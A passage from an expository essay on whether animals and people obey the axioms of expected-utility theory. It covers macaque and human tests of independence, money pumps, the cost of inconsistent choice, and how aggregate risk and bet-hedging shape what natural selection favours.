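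The monkeys' choices between sure amounts of juice were also transitive in all 141 trios tested, but preferring more to less was enough to pass this test, as it was for the mice choosing between drop sizes. The continuity result also has limits. No finite experiment can strictly refute the axiom, because the point of indifference might lie at a probability smaller than any tested. The worst outcome for these monkeys was missing a sip of juice, whereas people doubt continuity mainly when one outcome is death.

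### The same test for independence

Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, then tested independence in three macaques with rewards of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml. They used the common-ratio test and another called the common-consequence test, which goes back to Allais. An example of the second test starts with these two options:

- A: 0.25 ml for sure.
- B: a 10% chance of 0.5 ml, an 80% chance of 0.25 ml and a 10% chance of nothing.

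Both options include an 80% chance of 0.25 ml. Replacing that shared part with an 80% chance of nothing produces a second pair:

- C: a 20% chance of 0.25 ml.
- D: a 10% chance of 0.5 ml.

Under independence, the shared part can't affect the choice, so a monkey that prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

Each monkey took 18 tests of each kind, 108 in all. Preferences clearly reversed in only nine tests. Eight of the nine came from one monkey, which in each case preferred the riskier option in the first pair and the safer one in the second. This is the opposite of the classic human pattern, and economists call it a reverse Allais violation.

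Smaller shifts were much more common. In 50 of the 108 tests (46%), the monkey chose the safer option significantly more or less often in the second pair than in the first, and 41 of those shifts were in the reverse direction. In one common-consequence test, a monkey's share of safer choices rose by about 51 percentage points, while the largest shift in the classic direction in any such test was about 19 points.

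The common-consequence test provides better evidence than the common-ratio test. Suppose a monkey maximises expected utility but makes more mistakes when the two options are closer in value. In the common-consequence test, removing the shared part leaves the difference in expected utility unchanged, so the monkey should choose the safer option equally often in both pairs. In the common-ratio test, scaling down the probabilities shrinks the difference, so the monkey's choices should move closer to 50–50 even though its preferences obey the axiom. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues therefore count a shift as a violation only in the common-consequence test. They found significant shifts in 22 of those 54 tests (41%), when chance alone would produce about three. Seventeen of the 22 were in the reverse direction.

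### How probability weighting fits the choices

The leading explanation for these violations is probability weighting. It values an 80% chance of $4,000 at w(0.8) × u(4,000) instead of 0.8 × u(4,000), where w is a function that turns each probability into a decision weight. The weights for 0 and 1 stay at 0 and 1, but those in between can be higher or lower than the true probabilities. The Cambridge group used a formula from the economist Drazen Prelec:

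w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

When α is below 1, the curve has an inverse-S shape that typically gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. With α = 0.65 and β = 1, for example, the weights are 0.69 for 80%, 0.29 for 25% and 0.26 for 20%. Suppose utility is proportional to money, so u(4,000) = 1 and u(3,000) = 0.75. In the first common-ratio choice, the sure $3,000 is worth 0.75 and the gamble 0.69, so the chooser takes the sure sum. In the second, the 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 0.75 × 0.29 = 0.22 and the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.26, so the chooser takes the chance of $4,000. The chooser treats the drop from 100% to 80% as much bigger than the drop from 25% to 20%, although both cut the chance of winning by a fifth.

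For all three monkeys, the best-fitting α was above 1, which bends the curve the other way, into an S shape. The fit for the monkey with the eight reversals gave α = 1.86, β = 0.42 and a utility almost exactly proportional to the amount of juice. The fitted weights were 0.14 for a 10% chance, 0.36 for 20% and 0.99 for 90%.

We can use these figures to value the four options above, setting u(0.5 ml) = 1 and u(0.25 ml) = 0.5. When a gamble has more than one possible reward, the theory gives each reward the weight for getting at least that much, minus the weight for getting more. In option B, the chance of getting at least 0.25 ml is 90% and the chance of getting more is 10%, so the values are

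A: 0.5

B: 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.14) + 0.14 ≈ 0.57

C: 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18

D: 0.14.

This monkey should therefore prefer B to A but C to D, a reverse Allais violation. It gives little weight to the 10% risk of getting nothing in B, so it sees B as a chance at the bigger reward with almost no downside. In the second pair, it gives a 20% chance more than twice the weight of a 10% chance, so it chooses the smaller, more likely reward. An expected-utility maximiser with u(0.25 ml) = 0.5 would be indifferent both times, since A and B yield the same amount of juice on average, and so do C and D.

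Adding probability weights to an expected-utility model improved its fit for all three monkeys, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. But most of the improvement over a model based on the average amount of juice came from using a curved utility function. When Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues tested the models on a separate set of choices, weighting made the predictions more accurate for two monkeys and made no significant difference for the third. The main advantage of weighting is in the common-consequence test, where expected utility predicts no shift. Even there, predicted and observed shifts correlated only modestly across sessions (between 0.21 and 0.46).

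A good fit also doesn't show that monkeys compute weights. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues point out that noise might enter the valuation of the options in other ways and produce the same violations without any weighting.

### How noise can imitate a violation

A worked example shows how easily noise can create a common-ratio effect. The Cambridge models assume that the probability of choosing A over B is

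P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(V_A − V_B))),

where V_A and V_B are the values of the options, and a higher λ means fewer mistakes. With λ = 20, the earlier chooser with u(3,000) = 0.85 takes the safer option 73% of the time in the first pair, where its expected utility is 0.05 higher, but only 56% in the second, where the gap is 0.0125. If the errors are independent, the classic switch appears in 32% of attempts and the reverse switch in only 15%.

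Although this noise can't push one person's share of safer choices below half, it can do so for a group of people with different tastes. Suppose 60 people out of 100 mildly prefer the sure sum and take it 90% of the time. The other 40 prefer the gamble, and their preference is nearly four times as strong, so they almost never take the sure sum. In the first pair, 54 people choose the safer option. Dividing all the probabilities by four makes the difference in expected utility a quarter as large for everyone. The first group then takes the safer option 63% of the time, and the second group takes it about 12% of the time. Only about 43 of the 100 now choose the safer option, so the majority has switched even though nobody's underlying preferences violate the axiom.

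McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argue that noise can create the common ratio effect in paired choices, and propose using paired valuations instead. An experimenter could ask a subject what sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what sum would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected-utility theory requires the same answer to both questions, and random errors that average zero would cancel out over many answers.

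### How often people violate independence

This objection also applies to the human evidence. Blavatskyy and colleagues found common-ratio effects in about three-fifths of experimental designs, but noise could have produced some of those effects.

The common-consequence test is less vulnerable, but its results are mixed too. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues drew on 39 human experiments of this kind, collected by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko. People's choices shifted in one direction in about two-thirds of the experiments and in the other direction in about a third. Many of them repeated Allais's original test, and most of the others used similar probabilities, so the collection covers only a small part of the possible lotteries.

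*Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) tested a much wider range. It gave 126 people choices between lotteries with prizes of $0, $10 and $20, and mixed different chances of winning nothing into both options. Participants knew that one of their choices, picked at random, would be paid for real. Some individuals switched preference between pairs, but the group's average choices showed no significant violation of independence. The individual switches are weak evidence of a violation because nobody faced the same choice twice, so a change of preference is hard to tell from a mistake.

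These results suggest that people do violate independence, but that the violations depend heavily on the lotteries. The classic direction is more common in the common-ratio test, but it is far from universal. The monkey evidence against the axiom is cleaner because the animals repeated their choices many times, and their violations were mostly in the opposite direction.

### Do shared violations show shared ancestry?

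Okasha argues that the broad similarity between the rats' violations and people's suggests a common evolutionary origin. If so, the tendency probably dates back at least to the last common ancestor of rats and people. That animal was also an ancestor of macaques, so macaques should show the same pattern unless their lineage lost it or the experiments obscured it. But the Cambridge monkeys mostly violated independence in the opposite direction.

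Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues nevertheless saw a match between monkeys and people. They used the monkeys' results to predict the direction of the shift in each of the 39 human experiments, and were right 82% of the time. But always guessing the more common direction would have been right 67% of the time, so the monkey data added only six correct predictions. Human results correctly predicted 70% of the monkeys' shifts, compared with 61% for the same kind of guess.

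Seak and colleagues compared monkeys and people more directly, giving two macaques the same kind of test as 126 human participants. A model fitted to the people's choices predicted the monkeys' choices well, with correlations above 0.8. However, any two choosers who prefer a better chance of the top prize and a smaller chance of nothing would agree to some extent. When the team fitted the model to the people's violations instead, it failed to predict the monkeys' behaviour (a correlation of 0.08). The two monkeys also differed from each other in where their violations occurred. Both had taken part in the 2022 study, so the two studies of independence tested only three macaques between them.

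Seak and colleagues suggest that people and monkeys share a mechanism for weighting probabilities, because the two species' weighting curves did not differ significantly in shape, although their utility functions did. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the curves are the same.

The way subjects learn the odds may explain some of the disagreement. In studies that Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues review, people tend to show inverse-S weighting when an experimenter tells them the probabilities and S-shaped weighting when they learn them from experience. The monkeys had learned from thousands of rewards, and their curves were also S-shaped. Macaques have shown both shapes in different experiments, so the direction of their violations can't be fixed by inheritance, though the way they learn about probabilities might be.

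But training doesn't explain everything. The rats also had to learn from experience, yet they showed the classic pattern. They may have had too little practice, or the size of the rewards may have mattered, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

Similar behaviour could also have evolved separately, as context effects may have done in worms and in slime moulds, which have no neurons. Rats and people could have come to handle risk similarly because they faced similar problems. The best evidence for Okasha's view is that fanning out failed in the same region for rats and people, but that covers only two species, and the macaque results count against a simple explanation by inheritance.

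## What does inconsistent choice cost an animal?

Natural selection has not removed violations of the expected-utility axioms from rats and people, whether they inherited these violations or evolved them separately. This would be surprising if inconsistent choice were very harmful. The usual argument that it is involves the money pump, in which a trader exploits an agent with cyclic preferences by repeatedly charging it to swap what it has for something it prefers.

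### The money pump, trade by trade

Suppose a jay prefers raisins to peanuts, peanuts to suet, and suet to raisins. It has a piece of suet and ten sunflower seeds, and it would give up a seed to satisfy any of these preferences. A trader makes three offers:

1. a peanut in return for the suet and one seed
2. a raisin in return for the peanut and one seed
3. the suet back in return for the raisin and one seed.

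The jay accepts each time because it prefers what it gets to what it gives up. It ends up with the suet it started with and only seven seeds. Two more rounds leave it with one seed. If it had refused every offer, it would still have the suet and all ten seeds. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy was better in one respect and no worse in any other.

The trader doesn't need to charge for every swap. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a diner with cyclic tastes in pizza toppings. The diner pays a cent for the first swap, accepts the next two for free, and ends up with the original slice and one cent less.

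The money pump works only if the cycle is stable. If Waite's jays accepted swaps as often as they made the corresponding choices, a trader who offered each swap once would get a jay through the full cycle only about 30% of the time (0.82 × 0.71 × 0.52), even if the swaps were free.

The trader must also know the order of the animal's cyclic preferences, have all three foods to offer, and profit from the exchange. The animal must keep its food long enough to trade it, but foraging animals often eat what they find, which ends the trading and leaves them less hungry. The animal must also have little memory or foresight. A jay that noticed it had the same suet but fewer seeds after one round could stop trading, and a jay that foresaw all three offers could refuse the first. Philosophers have devised other money pumps that work on agents with foresight, but these also need someone to make the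 offers.

Wild animals probably meet these conditions very rarely. Many species exploit the choices of others, but this doesn't require the exploited animal to have inconsistent preferences. Some orchids, for example, attract male wasps by imitating females, and a wasp with perfectly consistent preferences could still mistake the flower for a female.

An animal with cyclic preferences could also waste energy even if no other animal exploited them. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Steve Omohundro in which someone with cyclic preferences among three cities wastes time on taxi rides between them. A bird with cyclic preferences among three feeding patches might likewise keep flying from one to the next. If each flight used 0.1% of a day's food, one lap would use 0.3% and a hundred laps 30%. But a bird that stayed in each patch until the food ran low would make few laps, whatever its preferences.

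### Losing food without a trader

An animal with cyclic preferences can lose food even if nobody exploits them, because at least one of those preferences must be for a worse option. Suppose a raisin gives a jay 10 units of energy, a peanut 9 and a piece of suet 6, and the jay chooses once between each pair. It takes the raisin over the peanut and the peanut over the suet, but then takes the suet over the raisin and gets 4 units less than it could have.

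If the cycle ran the other way, the jay would lose 1 unit by taking the peanut over the raisin and 3 by taking the suet over the peanut, again a total of 4. Whatever the values, a jay with a cycle in either direction loses the difference between the best option and the worst. A jay that chose by coin flip would lose the same amount on average. But a jay that consistently ranked suet first, peanuts second and raisins last would choose wrongly every time and lose 8 units, twice as much as the jay with the cycle, even though its preferences would be transitive.

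How much the animal loses therefore depends on how much the options differ. A jay that always chose correctly would get 29 units from the three pairs, so a jay that chooses in a cycle loses about 14% of its food. If the foods were worth 10, 9.9 and 9.8 units, it would lose less than 0.7%.

Context effects need not harm an animal. The decoy mostly shifted the hummingbirds' visits towards the richest flower, so inconsistency may have improved their choices. If they had instead moved ten visits in every hundred from that flower to the small sweet one, which yielded about 11% less energy per second, they would have lost only about 1% of their intake.

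Philosophers have also tried to make the argument without a trader. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy considers someone whose preferences cycle among three options and who faces all three at once. Whatever he picks, he prefers one of the others, so Levy concludes that he is irrational even if nobody can exploit him. Biologically, however, a hungry jay loses only the difference between the food it takes and the best food on offer.

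### Why selection against small errors is weak

Suppose a bird chooses between two foods, one that provides 100 joules and one that provides 99, and takes the worse one 30% of the time. It loses an average of 0.3 joules per choice. If one in ten of its meals involves this choice, the mistakes reduce its food intake by about 0.03%. If 1% more food means 1% more offspring, which probably overstates the effect, the bird will have about 0.03% fewer offspring.

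A mutation that prevented these mistakes would then raise fitness by 0.03%. If each copy of the mutated gene had that effect, it would take about 31,000 generations to spread from 1% of a large population's gene copies to 99%. In a population of 1,000 breeding birds, chance would matter almost as much as selection. A single new copy would eventually take over about 1 time in 1,200, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a mutation with no effect on fitness.

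If the worse food provided 50 joules instead of 99, the bird would lose 1.5% of its food by making mistakes at the same rate, and a mutation that prevented them would take only about 600 generations to spread. Selection should therefore be much better at removing large errors than small ones.

An improvement with no drawbacks would still tend to spread in a large population, given enough time. But if the mutation that prevented the 0.03% loss also raised the bird's energy needs by more than 0.03%, it would do more harm than good. Errors of this size could therefore persist if greater consistency required even slightly more energy.

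Large errors may also be rare. In the noise model from the previous section, a chooser makes fewer mistakes as the difference in value grows. With λ = 20 and values between 0 and 1, the results are as follows:

| Difference in value | Chance of a mistake | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45% | 0.0045 |
| 0.05 | 27% | 0.013 |
| 0.20 | 1.8% | 0.0036 |
| 0.50 | 0.005% | 0.00002 |

Mistakes are common when the options are nearly equal, but the animal loses little by each one. As the difference between the options grows, the animal loses more by each mistake, but mistakes become rarer until they almost never happen. The average loss peaks at about 0.014, when the difference is around 0.06.

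Systematic violations don't follow this pattern. The worms that turned away from trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was present might have done so even if trimethylthiazole had led to much better food. How much this behavior harms worms depends on how often they meet the two smells together in nature and what food the smells lead to.

### Does avoiding waste require a utility function?

Yudkowsky goes well beyond the claim that cycles are wasteful, arguing that if an agent never follows a dominated strategy, we can describe its behaviour as if it had consistent utilities. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* puts the idea the other way round: an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering must be following dominated strategies. People call these coherence arguments.

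One of Yudkowsky's examples applies well to animals because it doesn't involve a trader. A hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he pays a great deal to save one life but refuses a cheaper way to save another, he could save more lives by moving the money. He can avoid this waste only by spending as if he had set a single price on a life, unless some options are too large for the remaining budget.

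Suppose a foraging bird accepts a 2 in 10,000 chance of being caught by a predator for one gram of seed in an open field, but refuses a 1 in 10,000 chance for three grams beside a hedge. Feeding at the hedge instead would give it three times as much food at half the risk. The bird loses food and safety by trading them off at inconsistent rates, even if nobody exploits it. But Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems.

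The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that none of the theorems cited for the broad claim proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses from a set of bets, but they constrain a person's probabilities, not their preferences. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

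Thornley also argues that an agent can avoid exploitation without satisfying completeness. Suppose the job applicant from the first section, who stays torn between two cities even after a small raise, is choosing between Leeds and Bristol. She might turn down Leeds at £41,000 for Bristol, then give up Bristol for Leeds at £40,000, ending up with the same Leeds job for £1,000 less. But her preferences don't force her to make the second swap, and she can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy blocks every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences. It also never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can reason ahead.

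The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments for the axioms, rejects this kind of policy. He holds that a choice should depend only on the options still available, so the applicant should ignore the better-paid Leeds job, which has gone, when she compares Bristol with Leeds at £40,000. He adds that a wish to avoid money pumps cannot justify the policy on its own, since she could also avoid them by completing her preferences. Other critics argue that an agent who follows the policy for long enough will behave as if it had complete preferences, because its past choices will constrain its later ones.

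Gustafsson's objection is about rationality, and selection can favour a habit that avoids losses whether or not it is rational. Remembering a few rejected options may also be easier for an animal than ranking everything it might meet. But Thornley's policy protects only against losses as measured by the animal's own preferences. A bird with no preference between two foods could follow the policy and still keep eating the less nourishing one.

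Forum writer DragonGod argued that evolution produced capable minds that do not maximise expected utility, so training methods that work by a similar kind of search may not produce maximisers either. One respondent agreed, calling the focus on maximisers a holdover from the early days of AI theory. Salamon suggests in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* that maximisers may be only one of several stable kinds of mind. Steven Byrnes replied that agents that care only about the distant future will, other things being equal, have more influence on it than agents with other concerns. Salamon was not convinced that such agents would outcompete the rest, because they might find it useful to create agents with different aims. DragonGod's comparison with evolution is weak if training penalises small errors more heavily than natural selection does.

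### What inconsistency costs people

Any harm from inconsistent choice should be easier to find in people than in jays, because people trade constantly and often deal with others who would profit from their mistakes. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the research literature for such harm. Among 107 articles on money pumps and transitivity, they found no demonstration that anyone had been repeatedly exploited through cyclic preferences. They also found no demonstration of harm in 200 publications on regularity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

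There is a little more evidence on preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose someone with $2 would choose lottery A over lottery B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells her B for $5, leaving her $3 in debt, then swaps it for A, which she prefers. The trader then buys A back for $3, so she has no lottery and has lost her $2.

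Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether people lost anything because of them. In all four, experimenters exploited the inconsistency much as this trader does, and participants soon reduced either their reversals or their losses. In one experiment, the reversal rate started at 33%, fell by half after three rounds and was below 5% after the ninth. In another, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds. In a third, people reversed their preferences as often as before, but each reversal cost them 39% less on average.

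These results suggest that exploitation can be costly at first but that people quickly learn to limit it. However, they had unusually clear feedback because they could see themselves losing money. A bird gets no such feedback when its meal is 1% smaller than it could have been. When nobody exploited the reversals, the results were mixed. People became more consistent in several studies with repeated markets or auctions, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no improvement over six rounds with real money.

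Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. The researchers suggested ten studies, only one of which seemed to need a closer look. In that study, people placed bets that broke a rule of probability, but the bets were hypothetical. Another study found that people who did badly on a set of judgement problems also took more harmful risks, but it did not connect those risks to inconsistency.

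Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 problems. Those who violated expected-utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school. But average earnings are an imperfect test of expected-utility choice, because a cautious person can satisfy every axiom and still give up some money for safety.

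Consistency in beliefs may not help much either. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied what men believed about a screening test for prostate cancer and found no evidence that violating the rules of probability led to economic loss. Arkes and colleagues report that the sample was 125 academics, nearly all economists, and that those with more consistent beliefs were no more accurate.

Arkes and colleagues caution that inconsistent choice may be harmful even though evidence of harm is lacking. Most of the experiments were not designed to test for harm, and researchers who looked for it and found none may have struggled to publish. Laboratory bets would also reveal little about an effect as small as 0.03% of lifetime reproduction.

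Inconsistency is probably dangerous in some tasks. Male fish of the species *Astatotilapia burtoni* fight over territory and can work out a rival's rank by watching others fight. If one fish beats a second and the second beats a third, an observer can infer that the first would probably beat the third. A male that couldn't make this inference might attack a much stronger rival and lose his territory or his life.

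## Does natural selection favour expected-utility maximisers?

Inconsistent choices can leave an animal with less food, but getting the most food on average isn't always the best way to leave descendants. Populations grow by multiplication, so a bad year does more damage than an equally good year repairs. If a type of bird leaves 1.5 offspring per head one year and 0.5 the next, it averages 1, but its numbers fall by a quarter over the two years. In the model from Robson's *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996), selection favours expected-utility maximisers when individuals face separate risks, but it can favour choices that violate the theory when some risks affect everyone at once.

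### Separate and shared risks

A risk is idiosyncratic if it affects each individual of a type independently, as when a hawk takes one bird and misses its neighbour. It is aggregate if it affects them all together, as a harsh winter does. Most real risks are between the two.

Okasha illustrates the difference with two types of animal. The safe type always finds 5 units of food. The risky type finds 9 units or 1, with equal probability, depending on whether it has to flee from a predator. Each unit of food produces one offspring, which inherits its parent's strategy. Suppose the population is large and each animal reproduces once and then dies.

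If the risk is idiosyncratic, about half the risky animals meet a predator in any year, so the risky type multiplies by almost exactly 5 each year, as the safe type does, and neither gains on the other. If the risk is aggregate, predators are everywhere in some years and absent in others, so all the risky animals leave 9 offspring in a good year and 1 in a bad year. One good year and one bad year multiply their numbers by 9, while the safe type multiplies by 25 over the same two years. In the long run, the risky type therefore grows by a factor of only 3 a year, the geometric mean of 9 and 1 (the square root of their product). After five good years and five bad ones, each risky animal has 59,049 descendants and each safe one has 9,765,625.

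The two types have the same expected number of descendants even when the risk is aggregate, because a rare long run of good years would give a risky animal an enormous number. After 10 years, the risky type is ahead only if at least 8 were good, which has a probability of about 5%. After 100 years, it needs at least 74 good years, which has a probability of less than one in a million.

In a small population, idiosyncratic risk also lowers fitness, because individual luck doesn't fully average out. Okasha reports an approximation by the biologist John Gillespie, in which a type's fitness is its expected number of offspring minus a penalty for variance. The penalty is the variance divided by the population size for idiosyncratic risk, and the variance divided by 2 for aggregate risk. In a population of 1,000, the penalty for aggregate risk is therefore 500 times the penalty for idiosyncratic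 risk with the same variance.

### When selection favours expected utility

Robson's model also covers mixtures of the two kinds of risk. Suppose that a kind of year, s, occurs with probability p(s), and that a type's members leave r(s) offspring on average in such a year. Each year multiplies the type's numbers by r(s), so it adds log r(s) to the logarithm of its size. Since years of kind s make up a fraction p(s) of all years in the long run, the logarithm grows each year by an average of

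Σ p(s) log r(s).

The type with the highest value of this sum eventually makes up almost the whole population.

If all the risk is idiosyncratic, r(s) is the same every year, and selection favours the type with the most expected offspring. Let v(x) be the number of offspring that an animal produces from x units of food. The expected number of offspring from a lottery over food is the probability-weighted average of v(x), which is the lottery's expected utility with v as the utility function. An animal that always chose the lottery with the highest average would satisfy all four axioms, and it would still be averse to risk over food if each extra unit added fewer offspring than the last.

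If all the risk is aggregate, selection favours the highest average of log v(x). This is expected utility too, with log v as the utility function. Okasha notes that some writers have seen this result as an evolutionary basis for the logarithmic utility Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, without mentioning that it requires all the risk to be aggregate.

The combination of the two kinds of risk is a problem for the theory. The table shows three ways an animal could face even odds of leaving 9 offspring or 1. Good and bad years are equally common. In the partly shared case, the animal's chance of leaving 9 offspring is 75% in a good year and 25% in a bad one.

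| How the risk falls | Average offspring, good year | Average offspring, bad year | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Partly shared | 7 | 3 | 4.58 |
| Fully shared | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The individual faces the same odds in all three cases, but its type grows at different rates. A type whose members each left exactly 4 offspring every year would grow more slowly than a type facing the independent or partly shared risk, but faster than one facing the fully shared risk.

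### A better gamble that selection rejects

Selection can even work against a gamble that looks better for the individual. Suppose an idiosyncratic gamble gives 1 or 9 offspring and an aggregate gamble gives 1.1 or 9.1, both at even odds and both counted as averages per animal. The aggregate gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given number of offspring, and sometimes a better one. But the idiosyncratic gamble makes its type grow by a factor of 5 a year, and the aggregate gamble by only √(1.1 × 9.1) ≈ 3.16. To catch up, the aggregate gamble would have to give about 1.4 more offspring than the idiosyncratic one in both outcomes. In Robson's own example, an aggregate gamble on 1 or 9 has a yearly growth factor of 3 and loses to an idiosyncratic gamble on 1 or 8.5, which has a factor of 4.75.

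An expected-utility maximiser who prefers more offspring to fewer would never choose the dominated gamble. Okasha points out that avoiding dominated gambles follows from the independence axiom, so selection appears to favour animals that violate the axiom. But the first assumption to fail is that the random process behind the outcomes doesn't matter, which is built into the definition of a lottery. The process matters in Robson's model because it determines whether an animal's good luck coincides with that of the other animals.

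When two options are mixed by coin toss, the independence axiom holds if one toss decides for the whole population but fails if each animal tosses its own coin. With a single toss, the mixture's logarithmic growth rate is the average of the two options' rates. With separate tosses, some members of the type take each option every year. Their offspring numbers average out within each year, before growth multiplies across years, so the mixture can grow faster than either option alone. Independence rules this out because both mixtures count as the same lottery in the theorem.

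### Adaptive coin-flipping

Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, give an example of such a mixture. Animals choose between 2 offspring for sure and an aggregate gamble, in which everyone who takes it gets the same outcome, either 5 offspring or 1, with equal probability. If they all play safe, the population doubles each year, and if they all gamble, it grows by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.24 a year. But if a third play safe and two-thirds gamble, they average 4 offspring in a good year and 1⅓ in a bad one, so the population grows by a factor of √(4 × 1⅓) ≈ 2.31 a year.

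Selection therefore favours a type whose members each gamble with probability two-thirds, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging or adaptive coin-flipping. This violates the independence axiom. The gamble beats the safe option, so under the axiom, always gambling should beat taking the safe option a third of the time, but mixing the two does better.

Coin-flipping can also save a type from extinction. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, consider animals that choose between two actions, a and b. In 60% of years, a leaves 3 offspring and b leaves none, and in the other 40% it is the other way round. An animal that always chooses a expects the most offspring, 1.8, but a type that does so dies out in the first bad year. If each animal chooses a with probability q, the type's long-run growth factor is

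3 × q^0.6 × (1 − q)^0.4.

This is 1.12 when q is 0.9 and 1.50 when q is 0.5. It peaks at 1.53 when q is 0.6, so the best policy is to choose each action as often as it succeeds.

Brennan and Lo offer this as an explanation of probability matching, which experimenters have found in people and other animals. People who repeatedly guess how a biased coin will land tend to guess heads about as often as heads comes up, although they would win more by always guessing the likelier side. The exact match depends on the wrong action leaving no offspring. If it left 1 offspring, the best probability of choosing a would be 70%, and if it left 2, every animal should choose a.

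However, the model concerns a single choice that determines all of an animal's offspring, whereas people in these experiments guess many times. Suppose an animal makes 100 such choices in its life, under conditions that vary independently, and its successes add up. It would succeed about 60 times by always choosing a and about 52 times by matching, with little risk of disaster either way. Selection would then favour always choosing a, so the model doesn't explain why people match probabilities over many guesses.

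An animal that could predict the coming year would do better than one that tossed a coin. If each animal's forecasts were right 70% of the time, with independent errors, the type would grow by a factor of 2.1 a year, compared with 1.53 for coin-tossers. Selection would favour the ability as long as the brain tissue and time it required reduced the number of offspring by less than about 27%. If forecasts were right only 52% of the time, the reduction would have to be less than 2%. With a larger reduction, tossing a coin is the better policy, even though it violates the axioms.

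### Hedging by differing in caution

A population can also hedge without any animal choosing at random. Suppose animals choose between 1 offspring for sure and an aggregate gamble on 4 or 0.25. If they all choose the same option, whichever it is, the population doesn't grow in the long run. If half of them gamble, it grows by a factor of 1.25 a year. Heller and Nehama show that natural differences in caution could produce such a split. Bolder animals would gamble and more cautious ones would play safe, but each would maximise expected utility and always make the same choice from the same pair.

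In the ideal population, the boldest animals value an aggregate gamble at its ordinary average, and the most cautious value it at its harmonic mean, which is only 1.67 for an even chance of 5 or 1. Economists measure caution with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for an animal that cares only about the average and 1 for one with logarithmic utility. A population with coefficients spread evenly between 0 and 2 would be close to the ideal. For example, about 67% of its animals would choose the gamble on 5 or 1 over a sure 2, almost exactly the ideal two-thirds.

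Aggregate risk therefore doesn't force individuals to break the axioms when they choose between a safe option and a single risky one, the only case that Heller and Nehama analyse. But the animals in their model still treat aggregate and idiosyncratic risk differently. They all value an idiosyncratic gamble at its ordinary average, so some would reject an aggregate gamble but accept an idiosyncratic one with the same odds.

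### Can relative fitness rescue the theory?

In 1995, the biologist John McNamara showed that the type favoured by selection also maximises a weighted average of offspring, in which the weights differ from the true probabilities. The weight on each kind of year is proportional to

p(s) / r̄(s),

where r̄(s) is the average number of offspring across the whole population. Years that are bad for everyone therefore count for more than their probability, and good years count for less.

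In Heller and Nehama's first example, the ideal population averages 4 offspring in good years and 1⅓ in bad ones. Dividing the probability of each kind of year, ½, by these averages gives ⅛ and ⅜. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become weights of ¼ for the good year and ¾ for the bad year. The gamble is worth ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2, the same as the safe option. Neither choice has an advantage, so the population stays split, with one-third choosing the safe option and two-thirds the gamble.

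McNamara's weights depend on how the whole population fares, not on how likely an individual is to win, so they differ from the probability weighting that the Cambridge group fitted to their monkeys' choices, though the two may look alike. McNamara's weights also don't produce the common-ratio effect. Selection in this model favours expected utility when separate draws decide each animal's reward, and expected utility with a logarithmic utility function when one draw decides everyone's reward. Robson's model shows that breaking the independence axiom can be adaptive, but it doesn't predict the violation that experimenters have studied most.

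The economist Philip Curry, drawing on work by the biologist Alan Grafen, used McNamara's result to defend expected utility. If an animal's utility is its own number of offspring divided by the population average, then an animal that maximises its expected utility, using the true probabilities, makes the choices that selection favours and satisfies the axioms. The dominated gamble then makes sense, because leaving 9 offspring nearly doubles a line's share of the population when the average is 5 but doesn't change it when everyone else also leaves 9. As with the two "nothings" in Allais's puzzle, describing the outcomes more fully removes the violation.

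Okasha accepts this reply in principle but doubts that evolution could build such an animal, because it would have to track how many offspring the rest of the population was having. He thinks this would be demanding at best and probably impossible for most organisms. The difficulty is in getting information about other animals, not in ranking options. Evolution did make people care about their relatives, which can make it rational for them to cooperate when a selfish person would not, but he expects concern for relative fitness to be much harder to produce. Evolution may be able to produce only animals that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, and such animals would sometimes violate expected utility. Okasha leaves open whether this explains the specific violations found in experiments.

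Even an animal that could keep track would have no fixed preference between two gambles over how many offspring it has. In Heller and Nehama's first example, if everyone else plays safe, the gamble is worth ½ × 5/2 + ½ × 1/2 = 1.5, compared with 1 for the safe option. If everyone else gambles, the safe option is worth ½ × 2/5 + ½ × 2/1 = 1.2, compared with 1 for the gamble. An experimenter who recorded only what each option offered the animal would see its preference reverse when the others' choices changed.

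### Bodies that adjust to the odds

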